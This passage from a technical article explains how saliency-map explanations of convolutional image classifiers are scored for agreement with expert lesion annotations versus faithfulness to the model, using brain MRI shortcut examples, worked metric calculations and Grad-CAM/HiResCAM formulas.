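# Agreement with expert annotations and faithfulness to the model in post-hoc explanations of convolutional networks

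## Saliency maps, expert annotations and what a model relies on

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its importance to the output of an image-recognition model. Software usually draws it as a coloured overlay, and many papers call it a heatmap or an attribution map. Such maps are common in medical imaging. A network may label a brain scan "glioma" without giving a reason, and a radiologist would like to know whether the label came from the tumour or from something else in the picture. Researchers grade the maps mainly on localization and faithfulness, and a map can do well on one and badly on the other. Localization is the agreement between a map and the expert mask, the region that a specialist has marked as the lesion. Faithfulness is how accurately the map shows what the model's output depends on, and researchers usually test it by altering parts of the image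 and recording how the output changes.

### How the networks and the maps work

A convolutional neural network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and slides small filters across it. Each filter is a small grid of weights that responds strongly wherever a certain pattern occurs, and its responses form a new grid called a feature map. Each further layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps, so early filters respond to edges and spots and later ones to larger structures. The feature maps usually become coarser in later layers. The last layers turn the final feature maps into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

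Training adjusts a network's weights over many labelled images until the correct class tends to get the highest score. The label for a brain scan may be a single word, such as "meningioma", and ordinary training does not specify which pixels should lead to it. The network can therefore come to rely on any feature of the image that predicts the label in the training data. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut if it is not part of the intended task, as with a mark left by one hospital's scanner.

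A post-hoc explanation is computed for an already trained model without changing it. Most saliency maps are post-hoc, and the methods for producing them fall into a few families. Gradient methods calculate how much a very small change in each pixel's value would change the class score. Class-activation methods add up the feature maps of a late layer, weighting each by its importance for the class, and stretch the resulting coarse grid over the image. Propagation methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the class score back through the network to the pixels, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed it. Perturbation methods cover or blur parts of the image and record how far the class score falls. Shapley-based methods, of which SHAP is the best known, apply a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. They assign each region its average contribution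 to the output over every order in which the regions could be added to the image.

These calculations differ and can give different maps for the same image and network. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) includes an example with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, gives nearly the same fine-grained map whether the class is "cat" or "dog". Grad-CAM, the class-activation method that the paper introduces, takes its weights from gradients. It highlights only the animal that matches the class, but its map is coarser, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells for the networks used in the paper.

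### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". In one of their examples, one component of a system makes decisions and a second component, trained on reasons written by people, writes out reasons for each decision. The output will tend to be plausible because the second component learned to produce human reasons, but nothing makes it reflect how the first component reached its decision.

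Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Localization belongs on the plausibility side. An expert mask records where a trained person would expect the evidence to be, and the expert can draw it without ever having seen the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly advise against using human-provided "gold" labels in any test of faithfulness. Their argument is that an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and that gold labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. A misclassified scan makes the point concrete. The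 mask shows where the tumour is, but the open question is what led the network to the wrong tumour type, and the answer may lie anywhere in the image. (Whether plausibility should count in judging an explanation at all is a separate dispute.)

They add two qualifications that matter for heatmaps. First, faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so any method will depart from the model on some inputs, and a single counterexample does not make the method useless. Second, treating a heatmap as faithful assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A network may respond to a bright rim only when it surrounds a dark centre, and no method can express that dependence with one number per pixel.

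### What the expert marks, what the model uses and what the map shows

Evaluating a saliency map involves three distinct regions: the one the expert marks, the one that holds the evidence the model relies on, and the one the map highlights. Localization scores compare the map with the expert's region, and faithfulness scores compare it with the model's evidence. Clinicians mostly care whether the model's evidence lies in the expert's region, which neither score measures directly.

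Suppose, for simplicity, that a model relies either on the lesion or on a shortcut elsewhere in the image, and that a map highlights one or the other.

| The model relies on | The map highlights | Localization | Faithfulness | What a viewer would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion | High | High | The model uses the lesion (true) |
| Lesion | Shortcut | Low | Low | The model uses a shortcut (false) |
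| Shortcut | Lesion | High | Low | The model uses the lesion (false) |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | Low | High | The model uses a shortcut (true) |

Scores for agreement with expert annotations and for faithfulness to the model are consistent when the model relies on the lesion but diverge when it relies on a shortcut. This follows from their definitions. If a network's output depends entirely on a scanner mark in the corner of the image, and the tumour is in the middle, an accurate map puts all of its score on the mark. Its relevance mass accuracy, the fraction of its score inside the tumour outline, is then zero. Its highest-scoring pixel is also outside the outline, which counts as a miss in the Pointing Game. To improve either result, a method would have to move score from pixels that affect the network's output to pixels that don't.

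The same applies when a model relies partly on the lesion and partly on other regions. Let *r* be the share of the model's reliance that falls inside the expert mask, assuming that reliance can be divided among pixels at all. A map that reproduces the model's reliance exactly has a relevance mass accuracy of *r*. If *r* is 0.3, a map that scores 0.9 gives the lesion three times its actual share, yet it ranks above the correct map in any ranking by localization.

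A low localization score can mean either that the model uses the wrong evidence or that the map misreports the right evidence. Drawing on earlier work, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) note in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, that visual inspection cannot show whether an odd-looking explanation reflects an error in the model's reasoning or in the explanation method. A model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical relations, so a truthful explanation of it will look wrong. Yet of the 312 papers in the review that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020, about one in three relied only on visual inspection of hand-picked examples.

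A saliency map that disagrees with expert annotations can still show what a model relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82 percent accuracy at test time. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The team then found that 78 percent of the doctor images showed men and 93 percent of the nurse images showed women, and that the network was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, a retrained network reached 90 percent on a more balanced test set. If an annotator had marked clothing and instruments as the proper evidence, the original maps would have matched the annotations poorly. The network's pattern of errors and the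 improvement after retraining support the maps, because both can be observed without them.

Dividing the evidence into lesion and shortcut also oversimplifies the medicine. A tumour can displace the tissue around it or make it swell, and its position in the brain is a legitimate clue to its type. Evidence outside the mask may therefore be valid, even though the annotator was not asked to mark it.

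### A brain tumour dataset with evidence outside the tumour

The Cheng dataset is a public collection of 3,064 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain slices from 233 patients. Each slice has a label (meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour) and an outline of the tumour. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) identified the tumour type with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. The title refers to a horse that people believed could do arithmetic, but that was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language.

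Wallis and Buvat attribute the result to how slices were selected for the dataset. An MRI scan covers a volume, but the dataset contains flat slices from it, and they propose that the choice of slices carries implicit input from radiologists. This could happen with pituitary tumours, for example. The pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour will also tend to show the anatomy at that level, which remains visible when the tumour is hidden. According to Wallis and Buvat, no other paper using the dataset had mentioned the bias.

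Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, tested 44 trained networks on the same dataset, using the tumour outlines to hide parts of the test images. Balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the three classes, about 0.33 for guessing) was between roughly 0.80 and 0.93 with only the non-tumour regions visible, and between 0.36 and 0.48 with only the tumour visible. The networks in the paper's main experiment scored 0.92 to 0.95 on whole images of patients absent from their training data.

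The low figure is weaker evidence than it appears. As Li and Oluwadare themselves warn, the networks had never been given mostly blank images and might fail on them even if they normally made good use of the tumour. The high figure is harder to dismiss, because unfamiliar images would normally lower accuracy. But a hole cut along the tumour's outline still shows the tumour's position and shape. Li and Oluwadare also cannot say which cue the networks used, which could be patient identity, scanner or site characteristics, or tumour location.

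On such a dataset a poor localization score is hard to interpret. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on it and computed Grad-CAM maps. The network was about 95 percent accurate on pituitary tumours, but the highest-scoring pixel of the map lay inside the tumour in only 7 percent of images, and about 3 percent of the map's total score fell there. The maps may be wrong, or they may correctly show that the network identifies pituitary tumours from the surrounding anatomy, which Wallis and Buvat's finding makes plausible. Resolution may also play a part, since the layer they used yields a grid of about 12 by 12 cells for their images, and a small tumour fills only a fraction of one or two cells. Akter and colleagues say that their results do not establish whether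 features outside the tumour contribute to the predictions.

### The trade-off in the Grad-CAM paper

If an explanation can localize well without being faithful, or the reverse, then improving one property might worsen the other. Selvaraju and colleagues made an early claim of this kind in the Grad-CAM paper, writing that "a more faithful visualization is typically less interpretable", and vice versa. They support it with the extreme case of a completely faithful explanation, which would be the entire description of the model and, for a deep network, impossible to read.

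That argument concerns how detailed an explanation is. A map that highlights a scanner mark is as simple as one that highlights a tumour, and expert masks conflict with faithful maps when the model relies on evidence outside the area that experts marked. The paper mixes the two issues by counting good localization as part of its evidence that Grad-CAM is interpretable.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness using occlusion maps as the reference. These maps record how much the network's score changes when one patch of the image is covered at a time. For each method, they computed the rank correlation between its saliency map and the occlusion map, averaged over 2,510 everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. A value of 1 means that both maps rank the regions in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Grad-CAM scored 0.254, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies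 it by Guided Backpropagation for finer detail, scored 0.261. The other methods scored lower: 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation alone, 0.208 for the older class activation mapping (CAM), and 0.220 for c-MWP, which works down from the class score through the layers.

The Grad-CAM paper asserted a trade-off but claimed gains on both measures. Besides achieving higher correlations, Grad-CAM put its box around the wrong area less often than CAM did for the top predicted class on ImageNet, a large photograph collection (56.5 percent errors against 57.2), although CAM was slightly better when five guesses were allowed. All the correlations are modest, perhaps partly because the reference was made by covering patches, which creates images unlike those the network learned from. Photographs of this sort also make it easy to do well on both measures, because a network that recognises dogs probably does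 rely largely on the dog.

Among the older methods, c-MWP agreed slightly better with occlusion than CAM did but made more localization errors, 70.9 percent against 57.2 percent. The two measurements used different image collections, and CAM requires a modified network, so the reversal is only weak evidence that a method's rank on one property need not match its rank on the other.

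## How localization and faithfulness are scored

Take an image with five regions of equal size: two parts of a lesion (L1 and L2), a scanner marker (M) and two patches of healthy tissue (B1 and B2). The expert mask consists of L1 and L2. Suppose that a model calculates its score for the class "tumour" as

f = 0.1 × L1 + 0.1 × L2 + 0.8 × M

where each region counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. The whole image scores 1, and 0.8 of that comes from the marker. Now compare two saliency maps of this model.

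| | L1 | L2 | M | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Map A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Map A describes the model exactly, while Map B is badly wrong but would look better to a radiologist who hopes the model uses the lesion. Real networks rarely add up evidence so simply, and nobody knows their weights in advance, but a reader can work out every standard score for this network by hand.

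### Scores for localization

The simplest score is the Pointing Game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced. An image counts as a hit if the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the annotated object, and otherwise as a miss:

Pointing Game accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The original version calculates this for each object class and then averages the results. Map A scores a miss because it peaks on the marker, and Map B scores a hit because it peaks on L1.

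Because a single pixel decides the result, the rest of the map has no effect. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, give examples of what this hides. One map for "zebra" and another for "person" both count as hits, although 61.6 percent of the first map's total score lies on the zebra and only 14.7 percent of the second's lies on the person. A map for "horse" counts as a miss because its peak falls just outside the outline, yet 64.6 percent of its score is on the horse. (These maps come from a vision transformer, a different type of network, but the arithmetic is the same.)

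Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines it as

relevance mass accuracy = total map score inside the mask / total map score in the image

Map A gets 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20, and map B gets 0.48 + 0.46 = 0.94. *SS-CAM* (2020) calls this ratio the energy-based Pointing Game, applies it to bounding boxes and credits it to the *Score-CAM* paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019). Raatikainen and Rahtu's Weighting Game computes the same ratio after widening the mask by a few pixels, because the outer edge of an object may help a network to recognise it.

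Relevance mass accuracy does not depend on how the score is spread within the mask. A map with everything on L1 gets 1, and so does a map that divides its score evenly between L1 and L2. It does depend on the exact values in the map, not only their order. Squaring every value in map A leaves the regions in the same order but cuts its relevance mass accuracy from 0.20 to 0.03. Many methods produce separate values for the red, green and blue channels of each pixel, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tries ten ways of combining them, some of which involve squaring. Those worked best for relevance mass accuracy.

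The same paper offers an alternative, relevance rank accuracy, that uses only the order of the scores. If the mask contains K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that lie in the mask. With regions in place of pixels, K is 2, and map A scores 0.5 and map B scores 1. Squaring the values doesn't change either result.

Other scores require the evaluator to turn the map into a region first, by choosing a threshold and keeping only the pixels above it. Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient then compare this region with the mask:

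IoU = area in both / area in at least one

Dice = 2 × area in both / (area of the map's region + area of the mask)

Dice and IoU always rank maps of the same image in the same order, because Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Both are lower when a map leaves out part of the lesion, unlike the Pointing Game and relevance mass accuracy. If a model relied on L1 alone, a correct map would have a relevance mass accuracy of 1 but an IoU of only 0.5. IoU is therefore a strict test of whether a map covers the full outline of a lesion, but it is a poor measure of faithfulness when the network needs only part of the lesion.

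Medical images often contain many small lesions, and a single peak covers at most one of them. Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, which modifies convolutional networks so that they produce a map as part of each prediction, uses top-k localization precision for such images. The evaluator enlarges the map to the size of the image, divides it into squares of 33 by 33 pixels and averages the map's score within each square. The measure is then

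top-k precision = number of the k highest-scoring squares that overlap the annotation / k

With k = 1, it works like the Pointing Game, but with squares instead of single pixels. A square counts as correct if at least one of its 1,089 pixels belongs to a lesion, so a coarse map is not penalized for spilling over the edges of a small lesion. The score also depends on k. In the five-region example, map A scores 0 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2, while map B scores 1 for both. For k = 3, both maps score 0.67 because the top three regions in each are the two lesion parts and the marker.

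Berens also uses two measures that separate false alarms from omissions. Activation precision is relevance mass accuracy with negative values set to zero. Activation sensitivity divides the positive score inside the mask by the mask's area, so a map that leaves much of a lesion blank scores low even if it highlights nothing outside the lesion.

### How thresholds, lesion size and sign change localization scores

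Suppose the evaluator keeps every region that scores at least half of the map's maximum. In map A, only the marker (M) remains, so the IoU is 0. If the threshold is a tenth of the maximum, both lesion parts (L1 and L2) remain as well, and the IoU rises to 0.67. In map B, exactly the two lesion parts remain at both thresholds, so the IoU is 1. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the difference in IoU from 1 to 0.33, even though neither map has changed.

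On real images this can reverse a ranking. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compared the Pointing Game with a thresholded precision score, the share of pixels above half the maximum that fall inside the object. RISE, a perturbation method that covers random parts of the image, was among the best in the Pointing Game but came last on the thresholded score. Its maps tend to peak on the object but also have diffuse noise in the background. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) reports a similar reversal within an extended Pointing Game, which uses all the pixels that together make up a chosen share of the map's total score. Gu and colleagues had proposed this version because they found the original too easy. Guided Grad-CAM was the most accurate method for shares below 67 percent,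 and the paper's own method was the most accurate for shares of 67 percent or more.

Changing the threshold does not always change how methods rank. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) used Otsu's method, which sets a separate threshold for each map by splitting its pixels into two groups that are as uniform as possible. The study then repeated the comparison with fixed thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, on maps scaled from 0 to 1, and the methods stayed in the same order. It left out maps in which fewer than 5 percent of pixels exceeded the Otsu threshold, so the result does not cover the most concentrated maps.

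Lesion size matters because a large target is easy to hit by accident. A map that gives every pixel the same score has a relevance mass accuracy equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. In the five-region example that is 0.40, so map A, which is entirely correct, scores lower than a uniform map. On everyday photographs, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports that always pointing at the centre of the image gave 69.5 percent accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007. This fell to 42.6 percent on a harder subset, in which the objects covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another class was present. The shape of the annotation also affects the size of the target. In the 1,000 photographs used in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), the object's bounding box covered 59 percent of the image on average, and its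 exact outline only 18 percent.

Most methods score lower on small objects, but by different amounts. For Grad-CAM on the convolutional network ResNet-50, Raatikainen and Rahtu report a Weighting Game score of 30.5 percent over all objects and 11.9 percent over those that filled less than a tenth of the image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Over all objects, the plain gradient method had a lower relevance mass accuracy than Guided Backpropagation, 0.49 against 0.58, but it scored higher when the target object had more than 1,000 pixels, 0.82 against 0.76. A dataset with larger lesions could therefore favour a different method, even with the same methods and network.

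Part of the effect comes from resolution. Suppose each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 32 by 32 pixels and a lesion of 16 by 16 pixels lies within one cell. Even if the map's entire score is spread evenly over that cell, only a quarter of the score falls on the lesion. Some evaluators compensate by widening the mask, which helps small lesions far more than large ones. The Weighting Game adds a margin of about four pixels on each side, which more than triples the area of a square lesion 10 pixels wide but adds only 17 percent to one 100 pixels wide.

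Many methods also produce negative values, for regions that count against the class. Suppose that a correct map gives 0.45 to each lesion part, 0.3 to the marker and −0.2 to B1, where some feature of the tissue suggests another diagnosis. There are at least three ways to calculate its relevance mass accuracy:

| Treatment of negative values | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them as they are | 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.90 |
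| Set them to zero | 0.9 / 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Take absolute values | 0.9 / 1.4 | 0.64 |

With signed values, the ratio can exceed 1, or be undefined if the total is zero, so most evaluators use one of the other treatments. Berens sets negative values to zero. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values of every map, and Costa da Silva does so for SHAP. Taking absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for a diagnosis and evidence against it. If a network treats part of a lesion as a sign that the patient is healthy, that part still counts towards good localization.

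### Scores for faithfulness

None of these localization scores uses the model's output. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object that such scores penalise a map for correctly showing that a network recognises a car partly from the road. They propose the deletion and insertion metrics instead, which need no annotations.

For deletion, the evaluator removes pixels from the image in order of importance according to the map, starting with the highest, and records the model's output after each step. The output should fall quickly if the map is right. With n equal steps and an output of f₀ at the start and fₖ after k steps, the area under the curve (AUC) by the trapezoid rule is

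deletion AUC = (f₀/2 + f₁ + … + fₙ₋₁ + fₙ/2) / n

and lower is better. Map A removes the marker first, so the output goes 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and the deletion AUC is 0.16. Map B removes the lesion first. The output goes 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0, 0, for a deletion AUC of 0.44.

Insertion reverses the process: the evaluator starts with an empty or heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. A higher area under the curve (AUC) is better. Map A gives 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and an insertion AUC of 0.84. Map B gives 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 1, 1 and an AUC of 0.56. Map A scores better than map B on both faithfulness measures and worse on every localization measure so far except top-3 precision, where they tie.

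Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order in which a map ranks the regions. Any map that ranks the marker (M) first and the lesion parts next gets the same scores as map A, even if it gives the marker 0.34 and each lesion part 0.33. The scores also don't measure whether the evidence makes medical sense. Map A gets the best possible score even though the model's reliance on the marker makes the model unsuitable for hospital use.

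The evaluator must also choose what replaces the removed pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several common reference values: zeros, the average of the data, values from another training example, and a blurred copy of the image. In the five-region model a missing region contributes nothing, but a real network receives replacement pixels and may respond to them. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region restored to a plain background may look like a balloon, so they begin insertion with a blurred image, which has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The altered images may still be out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), a problem that the later tests ROAR and ROAD try to address.

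AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is an older relative of deletion AUC. It averages the fall in the output over K removal steps:

AOPC = (1/K) × sum over k of (f₀ − fₖ)

A higher AOPC is better. Over the five steps, map A has an AOPC of 0.94 and map B has an AOPC of 0.66. In practice, studies use finer steps and often stop early. Costa da Silva uses 100 steps and replaces pixels with the mean value of the image. AOPC figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies removed the same share of the image in the same way.

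*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which introduced AOPC, also removes regions starting with the least relevant. The output should stay high for as long as possible. The area between this curve and the ordinary deletion curve measures how well a map separates important regions from unimportant ones. It is 0.68 for map A and 0.12 for map B. If insertion uses the same replacement value, removing the least relevant regions first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so this area equals insertion AUC minus deletion AUC.

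IROF (iterative removal of features) removes whole segments of the image instead of single pixels. Software first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The evaluator ranks the patches by their average score in the map, removes them one at a time and divides each output by the output for the intact image. IROF is the area above the resulting curve, averaged over images, so higher is better:

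IROF = 1 − area under the curve of fₖ / f₀

Using the five regions as segments gives 0.84 for map A and 0.56 for map B. Dividing by f₀ gives equal weight to images with high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. Removing whole segments avoids leaving many tiny holes in the image, but it makes the result depend on the segmentation. If a small lesion shares a segment with healthy tissue, averaging dilutes the lesion's score, and removing the segment removes both. Akter and colleagues used 70 segments for each brain slice.

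Faithfulness correlation uses the size of the scores as well as their order. The evaluator removes many random sets of pixels, all of the same size. For each set S, the map predicts a fall in the output equal to the sum of its scores in S, and the evaluator compares this with the actual fall:

faithfulness correlation = correlation, over random sets S, between the total map score in S and f(image) − f(image without S)

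A correlation of 1 means the actual drops in output increase in exact proportion to the predicted drops. The five-region image has ten pairs of regions. Removing L1 and L2 lowers the output by 0.2, where map A predicts 0.2 and map B predicts 0.94. Removing M and B1 lowers it by 0.8, where map A predicts 0.8 and map B predicts 0.05. Over all ten pairs, the correlation is 1.00 for map A and −0.25 for map B.

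Doubling every value in a map leaves the correlation unchanged. A related score, infidelity, averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual change, so it depends on the map's scale. Both scores also depend on how many pixels are removed at a time. Nishankar and colleagues removed 20 random sets per image, each with 224 of about 50,000 pixels. Removing less than half a percent of an image at a time may hardly change the network's output. They caution that their findings about this score apply only to that configuration.

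### When faithfulness scores disagree with one another

In the five-region example, map A ranks first on every faithfulness score, partly because the model adds up its evidence. For such a model, insertion AUC is always 1 minus deletion AUC, so measuring both gives no more information than measuring one. This relation may not hold for networks that combine evidence in other ways.

Suppose instead that the marker alone produces an output of 0.6, both lesion parts together produce 0.9 without the marker, and all three produce 1. One lesion part on its own has no effect. One map ranks the regions L1, M, L2, and another ranks them M, L1, L2. Removing L1 from the full image lowers the output to 0.6, while removing M lowers it only to 0.9. But restoring L1 to an empty image has no effect, while restoring M raises the output to 0.6. The map with L1 first therefore has the better deletion AUC (0.22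 against 0.28), and the map with M first has the better insertion AUC (0.74 against 0.62). Both results are accurate, because deletion measures how much the output depends on a region when the rest of the image is present, and insertion measures how much the region raises the output when little else is present.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur among three established scores, namely infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For each pair of these scores, there is a model and an input for which they rank two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text and resemble single steps of deletion and insertion. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the evaluator removes the important words, and sufficiency is the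 fall when only those words remain. They conclude that "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. An evaluator has to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose.

A map's style can also help it do better on one score than the other. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few important regions, because removing those regions lowers the output immediately. Insertion starts from a blank image and favours more spread-out maps, which restore useful secondary information sooner. The paper prefers deletion because the images in its early steps stay close to the original.

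### The same scores for a model that relies on the lesion

If the weights in the original example are instead 0.45 for each lesion part and 0.1 for the marker, the correct map of the new model is map C, with values (0.45, 0.45, 0.1, 0, 0). Maps A and B do not change.

| Model | Map | Relevance mass accuracy | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
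| Relies on the marker | A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Relies on the marker | B | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.25 |
| Relies on the lesion | C (correct) | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Relies on the lesion | B | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Relies on the lesion | A | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.10 |

The correct map now does well on both localization and faithfulness, and map A does badly on both. Map B is now nearly correct instead of misleading, although its values have not changed. The two kinds of score no longer conflict because what the model relies on is close to what the expert marked. A comparison of explanation methods may therefore find that localization and faithfulness scores agree on a dataset where networks use the annotated object but conflict on a dataset with shortcuts.

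The table also shows why deletion AUC can mislead when comparing different models. Maps A and C are both perfect for their own models, yet their deletion AUCs are 0.16 and 0.23, because the output falls faster when a model depends on one region than when it depends on two. A network's deletion AUC can therefore fall after retraining because its evidence has become more concentrated, even if its maps are no more accurate.

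Localization and faithfulness scores can disagree even when the model relies mostly on the lesion. With weights of 0.3 for each of the two lesion parts and 0.4 for the marker, the lesion accounts for 60 percent of the output, but the marker is still the most important single region. The correct map therefore peaks on the marker and misses in the Pointing Game. A map that ranks both lesion parts first would score a hit, but its deletion AUC would be worse, at 0.32 against 0.28 for the correct map. This disagreement ends when the lesion accounts for two thirds of the output, because each lesion part then carries at least as much weight as the marker. Relevance mass accuracy has no such threshold, because a map that puts all its relevance on the lesion always scores higher than the correct map by the marker's weight.

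## What the mathematics of the explanation methods predicts

Maps A and B in the five-region example were invented. Real methods calculate their maps with fixed formulas, and different formulas often produce different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some formulas tend to put the score on an object whether or not the network used it, while others reflect the network's computation exactly and produce scattered maps.

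### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM and a later variant, HiResCAM, both start from the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Both also use the gradient of the class score, which gives, for each cell of each feature map, how fast the score changes as the cell's value increases. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map to get a single weight for the whole map:

weight of feature map k = average over all locations of the gradient for feature map k

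Grad-CAM at a location = sum over k of (weight of feature map k × its value at that location)

Grad-CAM then sets negative totals to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues do this to keep only features that count in favour of the class, and they report that localization is worse without this step.

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020) introduced in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leaves out the averaging:

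HiResCAM at a location = sum over k of (gradient at that location × value of feature map k there)

Suppose a network has one feature map with two locations, where the activations are 4 and 2. The last layer multiplies them by −1 and 3 and adds the results, so the class score is −4 + 6 = 2. The gradients are −1 and 3, and their average is 1.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 2 | |
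| Gradient | −1 | 3 | |
| HiResCAM | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 2 | 6 |

HiResCAM's values add up to the score. Grad-CAM peaks at location 1, although the activation there lowered the score, and setting it to zero would raise the score from 2 to 6. If an expert had marked location 1 as the lesion, Grad-CAM would get a hit in the Pointing Game and a relevance mass accuracy of 0.67, while HiResCAM, with its negative value set to zero, would get zero on both. If the lesion were at location 2, HiResCAM would do better on both. Averaging the gradients shifts Grad-CAM's map towards strong activations, which helps localization if those activations lie on the object.

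HiResCAM's guarantee assumes that the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, which multiplies every cell by its own weight and adds the results. The gradient at each cell is then that cell's weight, so HiResCAM's values are the terms of the sum and add up to the class score apart from a constant.

The two methods produce the same map if the network first averages each feature map over all locations (global average pooling) and then applies one linear layer. Every location in a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and both methods reproduce the older CAM up to a constant factor. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets have this design. In these networks, gradient averaging cannot explain why a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer misses the lesion. For all other architectures, including those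 with several fully connected layers, Draelos and Carin say that neither method is guaranteed to highlight only relevant locations.

They compared the methods on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, using a ResNet and a DenseNet that they had modified to avoid global average pooling. Grad-CAM had the higher IoU overall, 31.8 against 29.1 percent on the ResNet and 29.4 against 28.9 percent on the DenseNet, even with the best threshold for each method and class. Online workers who saw 250 pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. The map that departs from the network's calculation therefore scored better on localization and looked better to people. (Draelos and Carin also measured "explanation correctness", but as the distance from HiResCAM's own output, so HiResCAM's perfect result there adds nothing to the proof.)

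The advantage did not hold for every class, since HiResCAM had the higher IoU on the DenseNet for 9 of the 20. For airplanes, its IoU was 35.5 percent, against 30.6 percent for Grad-CAM. In two examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist could have mistakenly concluded from the Grad-CAM maps that the network relied on the wrong organ.

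### Highlighting what the network cannot see

A more direct test is to block part of the image from the network and check whether the map highlights it anyway. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG-16, a standard convolutional network with several fully connected layers, by permanently setting to zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature maps to the rest of the network. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows therefore could not affect the output. The network still reached 66.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5 percent for a version without the block.

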